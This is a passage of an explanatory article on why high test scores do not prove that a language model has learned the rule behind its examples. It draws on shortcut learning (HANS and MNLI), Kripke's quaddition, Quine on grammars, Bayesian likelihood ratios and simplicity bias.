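# Why correct outputs do not show that a language model has learned the rule behind its examples

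## What does it mean to grasp the rule behind a set of examples?

Induction is the step from particular cases to a general rule, such as finding the formula behind a column of figures. A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of text, continues whatever text a user gives it. Researchers give language models a similar exercise in which they choose a rule, show the model some cases that the rule produced, and count how many new cases it gets right. The count is quick to produce and makes models easy to compare, and people tend to read a high count as a sign that the model has found the rule.

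Nobody interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) denies that current models can produce significant and accurate results, but they disagree about how the models get them and how much that matters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise she sees no basis for trust. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. Part of the difficulty is that "finding the rule" can mean at least four different things, and a model can do one without the others.

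### A rule, some examples and a new case

Write f for the generating rule (the rule that produced the examples), x for an input and f(x) for the output that belongs to it. A small rule from Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, a set of induction puzzles for language models, will do for everything that follows. It turns one list of three numbers into another:

[A, B, C] → [B+C, B+C, C]

The rule replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the last two and leaves the last number unchanged, so [3,4,7] becomes [11,11,7]. The first number, A, does not affect the output. Li and colleagues allow only whole numbers from 0 to 9 in the input, to keep the arithmetic easy, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible inputs.

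A model can meet examples of f in two ways. One is training, in which a procedure adjusts the model's weights (the stored numbers that fix how it turns input into output) until its outputs match the examples. The other is the prompt, the text that a user types in:

```
[3,3,7] → [10,10,7]
[5,1,7] → [8,8,7]
[2,6,7] → [13,13,7]
[3,4,7] →
```

The model continues the last line, and a researcher marks the continuation right if it is [11,11,7]. Picking up a task from the prompt this way, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can work even for patterns that did not occur in training. The paper also makes the distinction between in-context learning and learning by changing the weights a little less sharp. Current language models consist largely of a repeated unit, the transformer block, and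 the paper shows that running such a block with the examples in the prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without them on slightly different weights. The examples therefore act like a small temporary change to the weights, although the stored weights stay the same.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) gives a more exact definition. The prompt is a sequence (x₁, f(x₁), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query), and a model can learn a class of functions in context if, for most functions f in the class, its output comes close to f(x_query). *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses nearly the same notation and treats the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Neither definition includes how the model gets from the examples to the answer. That is sensible if the goal is something measurable, but a model can then meet the definition of having learned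 f in context without doing anything that resembles f.

### Four meanings of "grasping the rule"

In the least demanding sense, a model grasps the rule if it gives right answers on the test cases. Every list in the prompt above ends in 7. Suppose a model adds 7 to the middle number, writes the result twice and copies the last number. It answers [11,11,7] to [3,4,7], and it will get full marks on any test whose lists all end in 7. But for [3,4,2] it gives [11,11,2], where f gives [6,6,2]. A shortcut is a pattern like this one, which gives right answers on the cases tested but is not the rule that generated the examples. Li and colleagues point out that a model can also rely on a neighbouring example. To answer [3,4,7], it could start from the output for [3,3,7], which is [10,10,7], and raise both tens by one, without using any general rule for lists.

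A stricter standard is right answers on every possible input. A model that meets it is behaviourally equivalent to f, meaning that the two agree on all inputs, including those nobody has tested. With 1,000 possible inputs, a lookup table can meet this standard without doing any addition, because it has one row for each list, with the correct output beside it. But the table is equivalent to f only on that set of inputs. If lists may also contain a 12, the table has no row for the new lists, although f still applies to them.

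This suggests looking at how the model gets its answers and requiring that it use the rule's own parts. In f, the parts are an addition and a copy. A model with those parts adds whatever numbers are in the second and third places and puts the sum in two places in the output. It uses the same parts for all 1,000 lists, so damage to the adding part would spoil answers throughout the 1,000 lists, whereas damage to one row of the table would spoil only one answer.

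Suppose a model adds all three numbers and then subtracts the first. A + B + C − A is B + C, so this model agrees with f on all whole numbers, however large, and no test of its answers could tell the two apart. It seems fair to say that the model has grasped the rule, since it has a general method that is right wherever f is. Yet "it adds the last two numbers" is a false description of what it does. That difference probably matters to anyone who wants to know what will happen when a part of the model breaks, though not to someone who only wants correct lists.

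Finally, grasping a rule can mean being able to state it. A model might compute its answers through B + C and still give a muddled reply when a researcher asks what rule governs the examples. Similarly, Noam Chomsky held in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that every speaker of a language has mastered a system of grammatical rules without necessarily being aware of them, and that speakers' reports about what they know may be wrong. Conversely, a model can print "add the last two numbers, write the sum twice, keep the last number" after getting [11,11,7] from the neighbouring example, or print that sentence and then get the sum wrong. A model can therefore have or lack the ability to state the rule almost regardless of whether it grasps the rule in the other three senses.

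The table sets four ways of producing the answers side by side. The last column goes beyond the range from 0 to 9.

| Procedure | [3,4,7] | [3,4,2] | [3,12,20] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the last two numbers (f) | [11,11,7] | [6,6,2] | [32,32,20] |
| Add 7 to the middle number | [11,11,7] | [11,11,2] | [19,19,20] |
| Look up the list among 1,000 rows | [11,11,7] | [6,6,2] | no row |
| Add all three, subtract the first | [11,11,7] | [6,6,2] | [32,32,20] |

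Researchers mean different things by learning the rule behind a set of examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, associate learning the rule itself with answering correctly on any instance, including instances outside the training data. Other researchers, surveyed by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, also care whether a model learned its task in the way they intended, so they consider how it reaches its answers as well as whether the answers are correct. Li and colleagues score stating the rule and answering a new case as two separate tasks. Two research groups could therefore agree about which of a model's answers were correct and still disagree about whether it had learned the rule, because they define learning differently.

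### What a test on new cases can prove

All of these researchers use generalisation tests, which give the model cases it has not seen. Hupkes and colleagues report that for decades the only usual requirement was that the test data differ from the training data. Researchers split one pool of data at random, trained the model on one part and tested it on the other. Statisticians call such a test i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the same mechanism must generate both parts and the same procedure must sample them.

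Output accuracy on a same-source test is the share of final answers that are correct. If D is the source of the lists and h(x) is the model's answer to x, this accuracy estimates the probability that h(x) = f(x) when x comes from D. Lists that D never produces do not affect it. If every list from D ends in 7, the add-7 shortcut has an error rate of zero, and more test cases from D would not change that. Over all 1,000 inputs, the same shortcut is right only on the 100 lists that end in 7, or 10%.

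People usually take a good same-source score as proof that the model did more than memorise, and with a large enough test they are right. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups, which fit the list example well. "Write the last number three times" fails even on the examples shown. A model that has stored the three examples, and answers [10,10,7] to everything else, gets those three right but fails on most fresh lists. The add-7 shortcut works on fresh lists from the same source, but only the intended rule, B + C, still works when the source changes. The same-source test therefore rules out the memorising model but cannot tell the shortcut from the intended rule, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Here the person who chose f decided that it was B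 + C, and nothing in three lists ending in 7 identifies it as the intended rule.

A different-source test, also known as an out-of-distribution or out-of-domain test, deliberately changes something. Here a researcher could vary the last number or allow entries above 9. With in-context learning, the new case is compared with the examples in the prompt, not with the training data. According to Hupkes and colleagues, much of this work assumes that a model that has truly learned a task should manage it in settings that differ from those of its training, so researchers take failure as proof that the model had not learned the task as intended. They also find no agreement about which settings those should be. Some researchers ask for new combinations of familiar pieces, some for success across many kinds of task, and others for success on datasets collected in a slightly different way.

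Passing a test with changed inputs is stronger evidence than passing one drawn from the same source as the examples, but how much stronger depends on what the researcher changed. Varying the last number exposes the add-7 shortcut but not the lookup table, while using numbers above 9 exposes the table. No change to the inputs will expose a model that adds all three numbers and subtracts the first, because this always gives the same answer as adding the last two. Failure is also harder to interpret than is usually assumed. A model that gets [3,48276,95847] wrong may have learned the wrong rule, or it may have learned the right one and made a carrying error.

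### Performance and competence

Linguists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of it in concrete situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence, but these do not show that the speaker does not know the grammar, because they can result from lapses of memory or attention. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker without such limits, so linguists have to infer the underlying system of rules from imperfect speech.

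Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. He describes competence as the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity, and performance as what the system does when prompted to express its knowledge. A person and a machine may perform equally well for different reasons, which is a long-standing objection to accuracy scores. A machine may also perform badly despite having the relevant competence, because something about the test gets in its way. Firestone is mostly interested in this second, less familiar possibility. In the list example, it would cover the dropped carry, and also a model that handles typed lists well but fails when the same lists arrive as a photograph. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* likewise argues that the way researchers administer a task can hide what a system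 can do.

Distinguishing competence from performance may make competence too easy to claim, since a defender can blame any failure on performance. Firestone grants that the distinction's theoretical status is still debated, but he offers a practical test. Researchers identify the constraint, remove it or impose it equally on both sides, and check whether the difference disappears. If the model still fails on small typed lists with easy sums, the defender can no longer blame performance.

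Competence has also taken on a slightly different meaning in AI research. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines competence as the general ability that a test is meant to measure, and performance as observed behaviour such as a score. This ties competence to the purpose of the test, whereas Chomsky tied it to what is in the speaker's head. The model that adds all three numbers and subtracts the first has competence if the test was meant to measure whether a system can transform lists correctly in general, but not if competence means having the same internal rule as the person who wrote the examples. The paper's definition is more useful for judging a score, provided that the designer says what the test was for.

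Under either definition, researchers cannot observe competence directly and have to infer it. The easiest evidence to collect is the model's answers, on cases from the same source as the examples or from a different one. Researchers can also ask the model to state the rule in words or code, as Beger and colleagues did to find out whether models had recognised the intended idea. Many current models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and researchers can grade those steps, although Mitchell warned in Quanta Magazine that such text does not necessarily match what goes on inside the model. With access to the model's weights, researchers can also examine the computation directly. They can look for a place where the model computes B + C, then change the numbers there to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

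## Why can one high score fit several different rules?

A model with a perfect score may still go wrong on cases that nobody tested. Even a model that is right on every possible case may compute its answers by some method other than the rule that generated the examples. A longer test can reduce the first uncertainty but not the second, so the two need separate treatment.

### From the tested cases to all cases

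When there are few possible inputs, it is easy to count the rules that fit a set of test results. Suppose a depot sends some parcels by air and the rest by road, and its rule depends only on whether a parcel is heavy, fragile, urgent or insured. Four yes/no features make 16 kinds of parcel. A rule assigns air or road to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Knowing the depot's decision for 12 kinds leaves four undetermined, so 2⁴ = 16 rules still fit. For each of the four remaining kinds, eight of those rules assign air and eight assign road. The 12 decisions therefore don't help predict the decision for a thirteenth kind, unless there is some other reason to favour some rules over others.

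A model that has seen 12 labelled parcels still has 16 candidates for the depot's rule. A researcher who has seen the model get 12 parcels right has the same problem, with 16 candidates for the function the model computes.

Fewer examples are needed when fewer rules are under consideration. If we know that the depot looks at just one of the four features, two parcels are enough to identify it. The first is urgent and insured, the second is fragile and insured, and neither has any other feature. Two yeses mean that the depot looks at insurance, a yes and then a no mean urgency, a no and then a yes mean fragility, and two noes mean weight. These two parcels are identifying examples, meaning that only one of the rules under consideration can fit them. With all 65,536 rules under consideration, identifying the right one would take all 16 parcels.

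Most real tasks have too many inputs to test them all, so researchers test a sample. If a model's true error rate on items from some source is p, the chance that it gets n random items from that source right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A researcher who sees 300 correct answers and no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound after n correct answers and no errors is roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to safety tests and calculates that a 1% bound requires exactly 299 trials without a harmful output.

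A model can have an error rate below 1% and still make errors that a small test would miss. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models on templates of mathematics problems that they almost always solve, using evaluations of a million items. On one template, it found failure rates of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. At those rates, a random test of 300 items would give the first model a perfect score about 93% of the time and the second about 83%. Where a model never failed, the paper gives its failure rate as between 0 and 0.00053%.

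The bound also applies only to inputs from the same source as the test items. Kaur separately requires that the test inputs represent those the model will receive in use, and a larger sample does not help meet that requirement. For the add-7 shortcut, correct answers on all 300 lists ending in 7 would give a valid bound only for lists ending in 7.

Saul Kripke invented a well-known rival of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition of his function, "quus" or quaddition:

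x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone who has never added numbers this large is asked for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if the plus sign has always meant addition, but 5 if it has always meant quaddition, a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Both rules would get full marks on a test of all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56.

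Kripke's sceptic grants a perfect memory and access to every fact about a person's mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that the person meant addition. Testing a language model raises a more modest problem, a shortage of evidence. A model that prints 5 for 68 + 57 behaves differently from one that prints 125, whatever it is to "mean" plus, and anyone can find out which it does by typing in the sum. But someone has to think of trying that sum, and there are infinitely many versions of quus, each departing from addition at a different point.

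In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) had GPT-3 and GPT-4 models sort strings of five words or digits by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They also altered the strings in 15 ways meant to trip up a model that had learned the rule only roughly. They point out that even 100% accuracy on the altered strings would not prove that a model uses the rule, because it could be using "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. Their ordinary strings drew on about 1,000 common English words and 100 French ones, so adding more of them would not have revealed the difference. The English words alone allow 10¹⁵ different strings of five, and any other made-up word gives another rival rule. The researchers settled for a feasible standard and treated a model as close enough to using the rule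 if it scored at least 90% on kinds of alteration it had not trained on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke's sceptic can also make quaddition depart from addition only for numbers too large for a person to add. Language models have a limit too, on the length of their input. If quaddition departs from addition only for numbers too long to fit, no test of the model could separate the two rules, because they give the same answer for every input that fits.

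### From the function to the way a model computes it

Even if a researcher could check every input, the method would remain unknown. These two short programs both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
def total_a(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))

def total_b(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Two programs can add the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One adds each number in turn, while the other calculates n(n + 1)/2 with one addition, one multiplication and one division. The programs are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they return the same output for every positive whole number n, such as 5,050 for n = 100. Any list of their outputs, however long, therefore fits both.

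In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) describes the same situation in people. He imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. (He admits that the real grammars do not quite match.) Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system and boys at another school by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides the speech of only half of them. A system fits the boys' speech if it describes that speech correctly, just as the law of falling bodies describes how bodies fall. It guides their speech only if it helps cause what they say.

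Output accuracy shows at most that a model's answers fit the generating rule. Whether the rule guides those answers depends on what causes them inside the model. Quine's own standard for guidance was stricter, since he also required that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it. That seems reasonable for schoolboys who learned their grammar from a book, but a language model can use a rule it can't state, or state a rule it doesn't use.

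Chomsky and his followers put native speakers somewhere in between, guided by rules that they cannot state. Quine did not rule this out, but he wanted to know what evidence could favour one of two equivalent grammars. Judgements about which sentences are well formed could not do this, because the grammars agree on all of them. The evidence would have to come from some other behaviour, perhaps a willingness to turn one sentence into another in some ways but not others. Quine thought that asking speakers directly would not help either, as long as nobody could say what the question meant. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered these objections adequately, but King disagrees.

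Researchers can also look inside a neural network for the computation it performs, an option Quine did not discuss. They can gather more behavioural evidence too, roughly of the kind he asked for, because equivalent models can behave differently after training on a new task. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the underlying problem parameter non-identifiability, meaning that different sets of weights can define the same function. They cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which transformers with the same loss (prediction error) on their original training task ended up 10% apart in accuracy after further training on another task. The two programs above would differ in a similar way if a programmer adapted them to add up squares. The first would only need to square each number before adding it, while the second would need a new formula.

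### What a run of correct answers is worth

A high score can be good evidence that a model follows the generating rule even if it doesn't exclude every rival, just as a clear blood test is good evidence of health. The strength of that evidence can be calculated with Bayes' theorem. The odds on the rule against a rival after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of the result if the model follows the rule divided by the chance of the same result if it follows the rival.

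If a shortcut agrees with the rule on 95% of the items in some source, and a model following the rule never slips, that model will always get 100 out of 100 on items from the source. A model following the shortcut will do so with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0059. A perfect score therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 169 to 1 in favour of the rule. A researcher who initially thought the shortcut ten times as likely as the rule should now favour the rule by about 17 to 1. The table gives the likelihood ratio for perfect scores with other shortcuts and longer tests.

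| Items on which shortcut and rule agree | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 169 | 4.8 million | 2 × 10²² |
| 99% | 2.7 | 20 | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One hundred correct answers are strong evidence against the first shortcut. Even 1,000 are weak evidence against a shortcut that differs from the rule on only one item in a thousand. It would take about 3,000 to reach a ratio of 20 to 1, which matches the 3/n bound because 20 to 1 corresponds to the 5% in that calculation. The ratio in the bottom row stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the test gives the researcher no reason to favor the rule over that shortcut any more or less than before.

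Real scores are rarely perfect, and a high but imperfect score can favour the shortcut over the rule. Suppose that a model slips on 1% of items whichever rule it follows, and that a slip never produces the right answer. A model following the rule then makes errors on 1% of items, and one following the 95% shortcut makes errors on about 6%. A score of 99 out of 100 favours the rule by about 27 to 1. A score of 95 out of 100, which many people would take as evidence for the rule, favours the shortcut by about 57 to 1, because five errors are about what the shortcut would produce and far more than the rule would.

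Kaur likewise concludes that the number of items in a safety test matters much less than how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ on each one. In one of Kaur's invented cases, a testing method draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the method fails once to draw harmful output from a model, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. If the method succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence either way. For the parcels and the lists, the equivalent is to write items for which the rival rules give different answers, which is possible only for rivals that somebody has thought of.

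### Are simpler rules more likely?

A ratio of 1 leaves the prior odds unchanged, but those odds may already strongly favor one rule. Hardly anyone expects a trained model to treat "zyrpluk" as another word for "lizard", and Sherburn and colleagues themselves say it may seem unlikely. This is the basis of the second reply to the argument, which is that neural networks tend to settle on simple rules and rivals such as quus are complicated, so a researcher can safely ignore them.

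There is evidence for this tendency. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a small network with seven yes/no inputs that could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. When its weights were repeatedly set at random, with no training, all the functions that came up often were simple, meaning that their lists of outputs compress well. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the bias survives many ways of choosing the starting weights but disappears in an extreme setting called the fully chaotic limit, where every function becomes equally likely. In that setting, the rules in the parcel example would again be evenly split, eight against eight.

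Transformers can show a similar preference when they learn in context. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, labelled strings of five to seven bits. Copying the first bit and taking the majority of three other bits both gave the right label for every example. The two rules disagreed on the last string in each prompt, and across 50 prompts GPT-4's answers followed the simpler rule of copying the first bit. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with that rule.

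Deora and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain the preference for the simpler rule in small transformers trained on sequences of symbols. In some sequences each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in others on the three before it. The second family includes the first as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. But it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences and so gives less to each. For an alphabet of two symbols, the simple family has two adjustable numbers and the complex one has eight, and each adjustable number lowers the probability that a family gives a sequence of length T by a factor of roughly √T. If both fit a sequence of 300 symbols equally well, the simple family is favored by about √300⁶, or 27 million to 1. When each symbol really does depend on the previous three, the complex family's better fit outweighs this penalty once the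 sequence is long enough.

However, the preference depends on the training data. Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on the complex sequences, and these models did not switch to the simple statistics when given a simple sequence. Training can therefore make the more complicated rule the default.

A more serious difficulty is that the generating rule may not be the simplest one that fits. GPT-4's ambiguous prompts did not establish that copying the first bit was the correct rule. If the researchers had produced the labels by majority vote, the same answers would have been wrong because of the preference for simplicity. In the list example, adding 7 to the middle number is arguably simpler than B + C, since it uses one entry instead of two. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against quus and "zyrpluk", which add an exception to the intended rule, but favours shortcuts that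 leave out part of that rule.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few symbols as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections needed where the rule fails. A complex rule takes more symbols to write down, so it shortens the whole description only when there is enough data for it to remove more symbols from the corrections than it adds to the rule. Their theory predicts that networks start with simple, misleading shortcuts and move to more complex features as the data grows, and networks on a partly artificial benchmark followed that order. More data helps only if it contains cases where the shortcut fails, since otherwise the shortcut needs no corrections.

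*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise treats shortcut learning as a side effect of the bias. In its experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. Standard networks tended to take the shortcut, but changing the activation function, the small formula that each unit applies to its input, could steer a network towards either part. So what counts as simple for a network depends partly on its design.

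Reizinger and colleagues tested most directly how far such tendencies can make up for missing evidence. They trained transformers on strings such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*, which follow two rules. Each string has as many *a*s as *b*s, and no *a* ever follows a *b*. A prompt such as *abaa* breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in the training data, and the usual measure of a model's fit does not depend on how the model continues it. The researchers tested whether a model would still follow the first rule by making the numbers of *a*s and *b*s equal. An ordinary transformer did so on 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs. Two others, one given extra training on helpful continuations and one on deliberately misleading ones, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

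This covers only prompts with zero probability, and almost any text has some small chance of appearing in a language model's training data. Reizinger and colleagues therefore prove a second result, using a simplified mathematical model of text. They take a source for which in-context learning provably works and change its predictions only on a few sequences that end in a long list of examples. These sequences are so rare that the altered version can be arbitrarily close to the original, by the standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and still give the wrong answer to the prompt. So a near-perfect fit to the training text does not by itself guarantee that a model can learn from examples.

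They attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies that a network's design and training procedure introduce, and do not conclude that models behave arbitrarily. An untrained transformer never evened up the letters, and the loss does not reward doing so, so the result needs another explanation. They suggest that such biases act like a prior over models and might settle some of what the data leaves open. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) builds on this suggestion by proposing that the relative simplicity of the rules should decide which one a model still follows when a prompt breaks the other. The ideal version of this proposal is uncomputable, but it helps explain some of what trained models do.

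This is a reasonable answer to non-identifiability, but where the ratio is 1, any remaining confidence in the generating rule comes from beliefs about how networks learn, which the test does not change. The 43.7% result also suggests that ordinary biases are a rather weak guide to unusual inputs, although it comes from small transformers trained on two letters. A large model with varied training may well do better.

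Simplicity helps less with the second gap. The experiments with random weights and with GPT-4 concern which function a network computes, and any function has many implementations. Quine considered the idea that an equivalent but different grammar would be "prohibitively complex and artificial", and replied that it does not help. If it were true, a linguist could pick the simplest grammar that fits, and there would be no question about which one speakers use. The question arises only because some equivalent systems are about equally manageable, like the two one-line programs for adding the numbers from 1 to n.

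## Which wrong rules have passed real tests?

The best-documented case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, labels each pair of sentences "entailment" if the first implies the second, "contradiction" if the first rules out the second, and "neutral" otherwise. The rule behind these labels is implication as the people who wrote the pairs understood it, rather than a formula. In 2019, BERT, a transformer Google had released the year before, labeled about 84% of the test pairs correctly.

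### Word overlap

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could correctly label this pair "entailment" by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, called this shortcut the lexical overlap heuristic. It would also give "entailment" if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge", even though that sentence doesn't imply the second.

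MNLI contains few examples that would teach a model to avoid this shortcut. Among its 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get them right with a second shortcut based on negation. The 9,815 pairs that researchers commonly use as a test come from the same source. If the overlap shortcut fails at the same rate there, it fails on six or seven pairs, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

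McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to separate the shortcut from the real relation. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Each pair is labeled entailment or non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. The shortcut is right on half the pairs. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut. One treats any unbroken stretch of the first sentence as implied, and the other treats any complete phrase or clause in it as implied.

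| Shortcut | A pair on which it fails | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Guessing doesn't explain the six figures, even though they average about 55%, because a model that guessed would score about 50% in both columns. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern either, because crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%). They averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%.

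BERT must have relied on more than word overlap to get its 84% on MNLI, because pairs with complete overlap make up only about 0.6% of the training data. Even on HANS, it didn't always follow the word-overlap shortcut. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where a model that always used the shortcut would score zero. HANS exposed a wrong rule for one kind of sentence, which was too rare in the standard test to reveal the error.

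BERT could also do better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, it scored close to 100% in all six categories. But when they left some templates out of the added pairs, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut in place of the old one. It had always accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". When they left out that template, its accuracy on such pairs fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the passive sentences still in the added pairs were all labeled non-entailment.

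### One hundred training runs

A single model might do badly by chance, so McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

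On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, the runs scored between 5% and 55%. On the simplest of these pairs, where the subject and object change places ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0% and 66%, and averaged 19%. But no run got more than 4% of the misleading passives right.

The MNLI scores alone would not have revealed which models were better. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful runs as using syntactic features and the others as using something like a bag of words, which ignores word order. It also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups' weights lie in separate low-error regions. This suggests that the runs had settled on different solutions rather than stopped at different points on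 the way to the same one.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports similar figures for BERT. Ordinary training gave 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the overlap pairs where the shortcut is wrong. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model against them raised the second figure to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. MNLI accuracy fell by less than a point, so the standard test barely reflected a large change in how the model handled these pairs.

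### Grammar tests that string rules can pass

BLiMP is a widely used test of grammar in language models. It has 67 sub-tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Zorro is a similar test with 23 sub-tests and a smaller vocabulary, for models trained on the kind of speech children hear.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) describes simple rules for choosing the right sentence in two grammar tests, Zorro and BLiMP, without using any grammatical structure. One Zorro sub-test covers which positions a question word can be moved from in English. Always choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" scores 100% on it. Choosing the sentence with "more" or "fewer" in it scores 100% on another sub-test,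 and in one part of BLiMP the shorter sentence is always right. The rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP overall. BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to children, scored 78.91% on Zorro and 60.72% on BLiMP.

This comparison is unfair to BabyBERTa because the researchers could see the test sentences when they chose a rule for each sub-test, while the model was tested on all the sub-tests without such help. A fairer comparison is with a program that learned from the same speech as BabyBERTa and predicts each word, or each part of speech, from the previous four. At least one of these two versions beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sub-tests, although BabyBERTa did better on average.

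The hand-written rules are, however, a useful check on the test itself. Each takes a few lines of code and needs no training or access to a model, and the result matters for every model tested. If a string rule scores 100% on a sub-test, a perfect score there is equally likely from a model that knows the grammar and one that follows that rule. The check also shows which parts of a test are worth keeping, such as the BLiMP sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, where the string rules scored only 50% to 56%.

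Even if the string rules score poorly on a test, a wrong rule that no one has tried may still pass it. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained small transformers on strings of invented words with the pattern A B C B A C, then tested whether the models preferred that pattern to A B C C A B when the words were new. A model that had learned only that no word comes twice in a row would also get every pair right.

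This matters because the experiment tested how many exceptions a model can see and still learn the rule. The exceptions had the pattern A B C A C B, which also never repeats a word in a row, so adding more of them would not weaken the shortcut. Models often scored well with more exceptions than the theory under test allows, and the shortcut could be part of the reason. Using A B C B C A as the wrong answer would have ruled out that explanation.

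### Cues in current language models

BERT learned sentence inference from MNLI's training pairs. Researchers usually give current language models only an instruction, so MNLI's quirks might matter less to them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this on eight language models by deleting words from the pairs. Without its nouns, a sentence like "The museum is not open on Sundays" becomes "The is not open on". In earlier work, people found many such pairs difficult or impossible to label.

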